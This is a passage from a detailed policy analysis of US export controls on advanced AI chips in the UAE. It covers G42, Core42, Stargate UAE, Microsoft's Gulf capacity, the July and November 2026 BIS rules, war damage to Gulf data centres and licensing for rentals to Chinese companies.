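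Only the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, has a named user. G42 has talked to other American hyperscalers about the remaining four, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, but no contracts are public. Five gigawatts is therefore the site's planned capacity, and the stage nearest completion accounts for 4% of that total.

Khazna is constructing the buildings for Stargate UAE. G42 says OpenAI and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, will operate the cluster, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Nvidia will supply its GB300 chips. The network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

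The partners have not named the owner of the chips in their main announcements. Oracle is the most likely candidate, because it buys the chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and rents them to OpenAI. The owner could also be G42, which would then lease the chips to Oracle. Ownership matters for oversight because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42. If G42 owned the chips, it would have some of the world's most advanced hardware and could look for another use for it at the end of a lease. It would supply little more than a building and power if Oracle, an American company, owned them.

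OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that the UAE will also invest in Stargate's American sites as part of the deal. OpenAI presents the project as the first under its OpenAI for Countries programme, which is meant to help governments build "sovereign AI capability". The cluster will be sovereign in its location, and Emirati companies will own at least the buildings, but the operators and the companies with first claim on the campus are American.

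### Is the first stage running?

In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, or by late 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). It was hurrying to finish the first 200 megawatts sooner. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, told a conference that December that the first stage would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The National (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were then working on the site.

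The third quarter ended without an announcement. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes reported that G42 still expected the first stage to start operating in 2026 but had given no date. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a paid press release from IT Business Net dated 17 November, still described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". The release is a weak source, but a promoter would have had good reason to mention an opening if one had happened by then.

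The first stage has most likely missed its target date by at least several weeks. But OpenAI may have started using part of it without saying so, because companies often bring a large cluster into service one hall at a time. There is no public evidence that any OpenAI model runs at Stargate UAE.

Chip supply may have been as much of a limit as construction. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42. At the Millbrook figure of 2 kilowatts a chip, those would need 70 megawatts, about a third of the first stage's capacity. Oracle or OpenAI could have brought in more chips under their own permissions, and the July 2026 rule later eased the limit.

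When the cluster opens, it will probably serve finished models more than it trains new ones. The Commerce Department described the campus as a base for American companies to offer fast services to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and business to advanced models. Both statements describe serving models, but they don't commit OpenAI to that use, because chips that serve models can usually train them too.

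### Microsoft's capacity and Core42's

The size of Microsoft's separate operation in the UAE is better documented. As of November 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $15.2 billion in the country between 2023 and 2029. About $10.1 billion of that is capital spending on data centres, and only a tenth is the stake in G42.

Before its September 2025 licences, Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The new licences bring the total to 81,900. The additional chips go into Microsoft's own data centres, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region*.

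Microsoft planned to ship Nvidia's GB300, which performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's figures. That gives it a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, about 12 times that of an A100, so the 60,400 A100 equivalents would be only about 5,000 GB300s. On 16-bit numbers, the GB300 is about 8 times as fast as an A100, which would mean about 7,500 GB300s. Microsoft has not explained which conversion it used, but the new chips would need only 10 to 15 megawatts either way.

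That is a small fraction of the 200 megawatts that Khazna is adding for Microsoft. The two companies expected this capacity to start coming online before the end of 2026, according to their joint announcement on Zawya. It would take about 100,000 AI chips to fill, so Microsoft either planned to use much of the space for ordinary cloud services or was counting on more permission from Washington. The July 2026 rule made the second plan much easier.

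The same figure of 200 megawatts appears in both projects, and Khazna is the builder in both, so they are easy to confuse.

| Capacity in the UAE | Building | Owner of the chips | Operator | State in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's existing AI capacity | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | In service |
| Expansion for Microsoft, 200 MW | Khazna | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Planned to start by the end of 2026 |
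| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Khazna | Not public; probably Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | Planned for 2026; no opening announced |
| Core42's chip rental service | Probably Khazna | Probably G42 | Core42 | In service; size not public |

Microsoft obtained US licences for its own chips and answers to the US government for what happens to them, while Core42 rents chips to its own customers under permissions given to G42. A customer may not notice the difference, because Core42 also sells a "sovereign" cloud service that runs on Microsoft's Azure. An Emirati ministry using that service has a contract with Core42 but may be using Microsoft's machines.

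There is no good public evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft trains or serves its own models on Core42's chips. G42 mainly leases data center space to these two customers, separately from its neocloud business.

### Why Washington distrusted G42

Before 2024, many in Washington thought that chips sold to G42 might end up helping China. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, made this case in a letter of 3 January 2024 and asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military*, 2024).

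According to The Financial Express' *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024), Gallagher wrote that G42 had active relationships with the telecoms company Huawei and the genetics company Beijing Genomics Institute, both already under US restrictions. He also alleged that G42 had links to Chinese military companies and intelligence services.

Much of the letter, which The Cipher Brief (2024) published, is about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Xiao had held senior posts at Pegasus (not the Israeli spyware), a subsidiary of the Emirati company DarkMatter, and ran a Pegasus subsidiary in Beijing. Gallagher described DarkMatter as an affiliate of G42 that made tools for spying on dissidents, journalists and American companies. The State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms-export law.

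These were a congressman's allegations, based partly on documents his committee had reviewed, and the Commerce Department did not put G42 on the list. But diversion was a concern even without proof of espionage, because a company that buys from both countries has engineers who work on both kinds of equipment, and Chinese suppliers may have access to its data centres for maintenance.

Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. By 10 February 2024, G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, a step Gallagher welcomed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Microsoft invested in G42 two months later. Reuters reports that the UAE later agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

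After the Microsoft deal, Representatives John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, asked US intelligence agencies to assess the ties that G42 and its affiliates still had to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese army. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their request, which also mentioned China's continuing interests in the UAE.

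Their doubt was reasonable because, although outsiders can check the sale of a shareholding fairly easily, they can't easily check whether old contacts still have influence or whether a related company has taken over a business that G42 dropped. Xiao, the main subject of Gallagher's letter, was still chief executive in October 2026. UAE officials have since suggested that G42 could become an American company with mostly American owners, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

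### War damage in the Gulf

The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, added the danger of physical attack, which had played little part in the arguments about China. In early March, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, damaging two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain by Reuters' count. AWS reported damage to the structures and power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places.

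Six months later, much of the damage remained. According to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying the data they could still reach.

A cloud region normally has several "availability zones", each with its own buildings and power, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this protection has limits when an attack destroys several sites in one region. If three zones each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But an enemy who can hit one zone can target the other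 two at the same time, so the chance of losing all three may be close to the chance of an attack.

The reported damage was to Amazon's sites, but Iran has also threatened the companies behind the Emirati projects. In March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that facilities linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, were legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

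Construction continued after the builders took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But six people told Reuters in September that the UAE is quietly revising its plans for the campus. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. The other four gigawatts will probably be spread across several sites around the country, some underground. Officials are also considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 said work was going to plan.

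A frontier lab's risk depends on what it runs there. A lab that only serves models from Abu Dhabi can keep copies of them elsewhere and redirect its users after an attack, if it has spare chips in another region. Training is harder to move because a large run needs tens of thousands of chips on one fast network. The lab can save its progress abroad, but it can't continue until it finds another cluster of similar size. Spreading the campus over several sites would limit the damage from one strike but make the chips harder to use together for training. The Gulf therefore looks like a reasonable place to serve nearby customers but a poor one for a lab's only large training cluster.

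Microsoft has decided that the risk is acceptable and plans to spend more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Smith says the company is adding to its pre-war plans, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Iran had largely spared the UAE since May, though other Gulf states still faced threats. Smith would not break the sum down by country or project, and gave security as one of his reasons. That secrecy may protect the sites, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out how much capacity is in service and where.

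## On what conditions does the US allow advanced chips into the UAE?

Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight named American companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a US licence. Other recipients there still need one. G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it, and BIS has told them to become American companies by then or apply again.

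The July rule is public, but most of the security conditions are not. They are in export licences, a contract between Microsoft and G42, and an agreement between the US and UAE governments.

### From single licences to a list

Before July, BIS approved exports one licence at a time. Microsoft has published how much computing power its licences cover, but not the safeguards they require.

Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024 came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between the two companies. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and commits both companies to follow US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. Press reports at the time said G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The agreement is not a US permission to export chips, although it probably made later permissions easier to get. Neither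 company has published the text, so outsiders can't tell what happens if G42 breaks it. The US government's most practical sanction is probably to refuse the next licence.

In May 2025 the US and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI. Reuters reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the US might allow the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. BIS has since disclosed part of what the UAE offered in return, a commitment to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. In August 2026 two House Democrats were still asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

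After the first approvals under the framework reportedly left it out, G42 insisted in October 2025 that it could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 the following month. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) gives the limit as computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, so G42 could choose a different mix of chips.

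This allowance let G42, which members of Congress had wanted investigated for its ties to China, import up to seven times as much new capacity as Microsoft's licences of September 2025 had allowed. G42's 35,000 GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, came to about 2.1 billion TPP, while Microsoft's 60,400 A100 equivalents, at 4,992 TPP each, came to about 0.3 billion. The ratio is closer to five if one compares the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers.

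| Date | Permission or agreement | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 | Its existence and general subjects | The text and any penalties |
| May 2025 | US–UAE framework | The UAE's promise of matching investment | The text and any chip quota |
| September 2025 | Licences for Microsoft | 60,400 A100 equivalents | The required safeguards |
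| November 2025 | Authorisation for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | The security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | BIS rule | The full text | Any side agreements |

### How the security conditions work

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 authorisation conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Most of what outsiders know comes from G42. In its press release on the authorisation, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 promised that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), would govern the new chips. Core42 also uses the RTE. In October 2024, Core42 executive Talal Al Kaissi told The National (2024) that the company had "invested heavily" in compliance over the previous eight to twelve months.

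In February 2026, G42 described the RTE's controls and announced plans for a further tracking system. The public description suggests roughly the following procedure if an Emirati bank wants to rent 500 chips from Core42.

Core42 would first check who owns the bank, where any parent company is headquartered and what the bank wants to do with the chips. This check is the control most likely to stop a Chinese company from renting through an Emirati front company, but it is also the easiest to defeat because it depends on ownership records and the customer's honesty.

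The bank's 500 chips would sit in a controlled area of the data centre, with limits on who could enter the room and who could log in to the machines. G42 also lists "segregation mechanisms" but doesn't say whether these are separate buildings, separate networks or only software partitions. If an administrator makes a mistake on another system, a separate network can still work as a barrier, but a software partition may not.

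Core42's employees would need screening and specific authorisation to work on the cluster. Neither G42's description nor the published part of the US conditions includes a rule on nationality. G42's description also doesn't mention Chinese equipment, although the company's chief executive promised in 2023 to phase it out. A ban on Chinese equipment would have to cover network switches as well as chips.

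While the bank used the chips, Core42 would monitor the cluster and keep logs. The US government would receive reports, but their frequency and contents aren't public. A possible model is BIS's programme for approving data-centre operators in advance, which CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes as voluntary and subject to rigorous compliance measures. Operators in that programme accept on-site reviews by US officials. There is no public confirmation that G42 has accepted the same terms.

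G42 intends to add what it calls a Common Operating Picture, a continuous record of where the chips are, who controls them and what they may be used for. It has not said how it would verify a chip's location. One method engineers have proposed is to send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Abu Dhabi receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, some 6,400 kilometres away, would take at least 64 milliseconds. The test would not detect someone in Shanghai using a chip in Abu Dhabi remotely.

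G42 proposes to address that problem by cryptographically tracking how customers use the clusters, down to the level of tokens. If "tokens" means the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, Core42 could count them fairly easily for models it runs itself, but this would be much harder for a customer who rents bare machines and loads its own software.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the plan before a House committee. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that he called it a voluntary pilot that "could" give American policymakers total transparency about G42's clusters. Helberg was expressing a hope, since G42 had only just announced the system.

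### Who checks the Regulated Technology Environment?

G42 says it developed the RTE in close coordination with the US and UAE governments. Its November 2025 release, in the version published by TradeArabia, describes the system as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. BIS probably examined the security arrangements before authorising 35,000 GB300 equivalents, but neither government has published an assessment, and G42 does not name an outside auditor.

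The closest thing to an external standard is NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. G42 says its controls are aligned with the catalogue's "principles". That is a much looser claim than meeting the hundreds of individual controls, which an auditor can test.

The public descriptions also come mainly from people responsible for the system. According to the speaker biography in AI Infra Summit's *Alex Trafton*, Core42's head of security led the RTE's implementation while he was at G42. This leaves outsiders without an independent report of whether the controls work or have ever failed.

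BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can visit companies to check on controlled goods. On a visit, the officer can confirm that a rack of chips is still in its data hall. To learn who has been using the chips, the officer would also need the logs and some way to test whether they are complete.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July, four days before the Federal Register published it. It moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which list countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, respectively, to A:5, which includes Britain and Norway.

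On its own, moving the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5 would have freed almost every buyer there from the licence requirement for chips, because BIS was by then enforcing it only for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS prevented this by keeping a special requirement for the UAE and exempting only the entities named in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, this preserves the requirement that had applied under D:4. An unlisted Emirati company therefore lacks the access to chips that a British company has, even though the UAE is now in A:5.

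The list has three parts.

| Approved entities | Advanced chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

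Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is a standing permission to send many controlled goods to trusted recipients without individual licences. It covers some military items and satellites, as well as thermal cameras that a data centre might use for security. G42 and Core42 don't qualify for it. A note beneath their entry refers to deliveries under STA, but this looks like a drafting mistake, since the entry authorises only advanced computing items.

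The UAE government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, so a state investment fund can't import chips just because the government owns it. Khazna, which builds G42's data centres, is not approved either. BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries, but of G42's subsidiaries it named only Core42 and one other. Khazna may not need approval if it supplies only a building and someone else receives the chips. Anthropic is not approved, but Microsoft can offer Anthropic's models on Microsoft's own chips in the UAE.

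To ship without a licence, the exporter must ensure that the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and every end user are on the list. Under the EAR, an end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. A company that rents Core42's chips over a network never receives them. On the ordinary reading, Core42's customers therefore don't have to be on the list, and the Emirati bank could rent chips that it would need a licence to buy.

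The rule does not require listed entities to meet a security standard, operate the RTE, report on customers or admit an auditor. BIS normally imposes such conditions through individual licences, and those it set in November 2025 still apply to chips shipped under that authorisation. For chips that G42 has received since July without a licence, any equivalent duty must come from the unpublished framework, some other agreement or G42's own policy. BIS expects the rule, which also covers many goods besides chips, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, so it would review about 50 fewer transactions before export.

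BIS also said it "intends to favorably review" applications for exports of chips and servers involving MGX, the Emirati investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. MGX is not an approved entity, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes. It still needs licences, which BIS can refuse. BIS did not explain why an investment company would need the chips or why it singled out MGX.

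### What would make G42 an American company?

Under the supplement, the approval of G42 and Core42 will "automatically expire" on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives 10 April, but the published rule has the earlier date.

The demand that the two companies "become U.S. companies" appears in BIS's explanation of the rule but not in the supplement's note on the expiry. On a literal reading, changing nationality would not be enough, because the approval would still lapse unless BIS issued a notice. It may not be necessary either, since BIS also allowed the companies to apply for renewed approval if they remain Emirati. The common summary that G42 must become American within nine months is therefore too simple, although the deadline is real.

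BIS has not defined "US company". The term could mean a company registered in the United States, one headquartered there or one controlled by Americans. The eight companies on the American part of the list are described as "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that a US headquarters might be enough. But G42 could register a holding company in Delaware within days and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge of all the businesses under it. If BIS accepted that, American courts and regulators would have more power over the company, but the change would do very little to address the suspicion that led to the condition.

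G42 began to explore a change of ownership soon after the rule. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September the company was holding preliminary talks about an American majority shareholder, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). Another option was to set up a new company in the United States, and G42 had not yet made a final decision.

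Even a majority stake might not give American investors control of G42. If they bought 51 of every 100 shares, with one vote each, and the 49 that stayed in Abu Dhabi carried ten votes each, the Emirati owners would have 490 votes against 51. Technology companies often use such arrangements, and the July rule does not exclude them. If American investors did take control, G42 would no longer be sovereign by ownership. The machines would stay in the UAE, but the country would lose control of the company through which it was meant to own them.

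The alternative is to apply under § 748.3(c) of the EAR, the procedure for requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. G42 would have to apply by 2 March to be sure of an answer by 6 April. The rule lists the applicant's compliance record as a factor in one type of approval, but otherwise the decision depends on a broad judgement of American interests. The departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role in this procedure.

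In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the same amount of computing power as G42, on the same announced condition of strict security and reporting. The July rule left Saudi Arabia in D:4, so Humain must still apply for licences. But it faces no deadline and no requirement to become American, and BIS can attach new security conditions each time it applies. Humain's less generous treatment may well be better for oversight.

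### One shipment to four recipients

Suppose an American supplier wants to send 1,000 GB300s to the UAE on either 1 April or 1 May 2027. Assume that BIS has not extended or withdrawn anyone's approval by then, and that the supplier has no reason to think the chips will serve a Chinese company.

| Recipient | 1 April 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Core42 | No licence | Licence needed |
| Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary | No licence | No licence |
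| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to favour the application | The same |
| An unlisted Emirati company | Licence needed | The same |

If Core42 received the chips in April, it could keep them in May, because the expiry applies only to new exports and transfers. It would need a licence to sell 200 of them to an unlisted company, even if the chips stayed in the same building, but it could probably rent them to that company without one.

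An American company's subsidiary is covered if its parent is on the list. Microsoft's subsidiary is covered, but one belonging to Anthropic would need a licence or a successful application to join the list. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* confirms that the UAE's move to Country Group A:5 does not by itself exempt unlisted recipients from the licence requirement.

Whether the 6 April deadline affects Stargate UAE depends on who receives the chips. If Oracle or OpenAI does, deliveries should be able to continue, because their approval has no end date. If G42 does, deliveries after that date will need a renewed approval or individual licences. The partners have not made clear publicly who the recipient is, so it is hard to judge how much of the cluster depends on G42's change of nationality.

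### What the November 2026 rule changed for the UAE

The next major rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) does not include the UAE among these countries, and BIS has announced no change to the list of approved entities in the UAE.

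The more important change for Core42 is that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS put this control in Part 744 of the EAR, and had warned in July that a place on the Emirati list does not override that part. Core42 and Microsoft can therefore lose licence-free treatment for a shipment because of who will use the chips.

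In July, BIS kept the licence requirement for the most powerful chips in the UAE by continuing to enforce a worldwide requirement there, which it did not enforce in most other places. In November it repealed the worldwide requirement, so whether unlisted Emirati companies still need a licence for these chips depends on how the replacement provision treats the UAE. It would be surprising if BIS had exempted them by accident. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a general tightening and mentions no relaxation for the Gulf, but an exporter would be wise to check the exact wording before shipping.

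The November rule also makes the treatment of American companies in the UAE look oddly strict. Because Anthropic is headquartered in the United States, it could receive chips in Singapore without a licence if the exporter met certain reporting duties, but in the UAE it would need to be on the list.

BIS has also warned that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The UAE had been in A:5 for only four months, and it now has more to lose if an Emirati provider rents chips to a forbidden customer.

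### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that chips might reach China. In a letter of 5 August 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the UAE has long been a hub for illicit shipments to China and the Middle East. She pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls, and called it the only A:5 country outside all of them. Warren also cited a Politico report that officials had overruled warnings from career staff, and a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted Chinese plans to use the relationship with G42 to steal technology.

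House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked what the UAE had done to earn the upgrade. Their letter wrongly associates groups D:3 and D:4 with US arms embargoes, which are covered by D:5, but their main question is still a good one. BIS cited the country's record as a military partner and its commitment to export controls as reasons for the upgrade, but published no evidence that Emirati companies had stopped cooperating with China on AI.

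BIS replies most fully in the rule itself, which describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and mentions a BIS officer there who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also cites the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. This may be a sound diplomatic reason for the upgrade, but it doesn't show that the UAE will guard the chips well.

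Enforcement is a related worry, because a shortage of inspectors matters more when fewer shipments go through a licence review. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler maintained that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever". A day later, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that he considered enforcement understaffed, though the two claims could both be true.

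Remote rental is probably a greater danger than physical smuggling from a large Emirati campus. Suppliers usually deliver GB300s in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, and a missing rack would be hard to hide from even an occasional inspector. Remote rental needs no smuggling. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics made this point within days of the July rule. The November rule partly addresses the criticism by requiring a licence for large-scale rental to Chinese companies, but it still relies on providers to identify their customers correctly.

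Warren has also accused the administration of a conflict of interest. Emirati investors linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly put about half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company associated with President Trump's family. The House Democrats say Tahnoon bought a 49% stake in the days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and cite press reports that the family received about $187 million from the purchase. Warren says the president himself received $263 million, based on his financial disclosure, in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on the day BIS announced the rule.

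MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to a CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced it, but nobody would expect a regulation to record an improper motive. Kessler testified that he had not discussed UAE export rules with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. According to the House Democrats, he did not answer when they asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had.

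The public record therefore shows a serious conflict of interest, but not that the conflict caused the decision. The May 2025 framework, the war with Iran and the promised investment in American data centres could each explain much of the rule. They explain the promise to MGX less well, since BIS gave no reason for it.

Core42 responds that the change will improve security. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Al Kaissi, by then its chief executive, made that case in July and called some of the commentary "inaccurate". He also stressed that controls have to be "verified" and practical, at an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. The argument has some force, because G42 has a strong commercial reason to protect American chips if it wants to keep buying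 them, and a supplier that Washington shuts out would have less reason to cooperate. G42 could strengthen the argument by publishing an independent audit of the RTE, including how the auditor tested its customer screening.

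## What must a provider do if it also rents chips to Chinese companies?

Since 19 November 2026, a provider has needed a US licence to give a Chinese company access to more than about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips, even if the data centre is in Norway and the customer is registered in Singapore. Providers that were already above that level have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those without one by then must shrink or end the service, or they risk losing their supply of new American chips.

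Nscale has the most obvious problem of the providers that serve frontier labs. Its largest contracts are with Microsoft and Anthropic, but about 73% of its 2025 revenue came from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### Why renting was allowed

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to deliver advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026). The requirement applies if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country.

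In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a customer who runs a job on someone else's computer and gets back the result arguably receives none of these.

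ByteDance therefore needed a licence to take delivery of 1,000 advanced chips in Singapore, but not to rent the same chips from a British company in Norway. This distinction mattered little in 2009, but it has become very important now that companies train large models on rented clusters and get nearly all the benefit of the chips without owning them.

The Biden administration moved towards closing the gap in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips usually called the *AI Diffusion Rule*. Under the rule, renting out computing power to train a very large model for a company based in certain countries became a "red flag", meaning that the supplier should ask more questions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

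That announcement also left exporters unsure whether BIS had suspended the older headquarters-based requirement, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it from one part of the EAR to another, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* argues that non-enforcement had put exporters back under the earlier version of the requirement. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied.

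The November 2026 rule settled whether a Chinese company could rent chips, which the guidance had left open. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What needs a licence now

The November rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but BIS may still amend it in response to comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The provision on renting is § 744.24 of the EAR.

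Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence from BIS if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that gives a company from a D:5 country or Macau access to a significant volume of computing power. This duty can fall on the supplier that ships the servers or on the neocloud that runs them. BIS has not declared that renting out a chip is itself an export.

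"Knowledge" is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. Suppose a newly registered Dublin company wants to rent 500 B200s at Millbrook, the invented British site, and pays from a bank account in Shenzhen. A sales manager who decides not to find out who owns the company would probably have knowledge legally. BIS expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control.

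Whether the new control applies depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Some reports have confused this with the location of the data centre or the user. The summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) refers to data centres in arms-embargoed nations, but the control applies to data centres everywhere. ByteDance rents from Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., but the control still applies because the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

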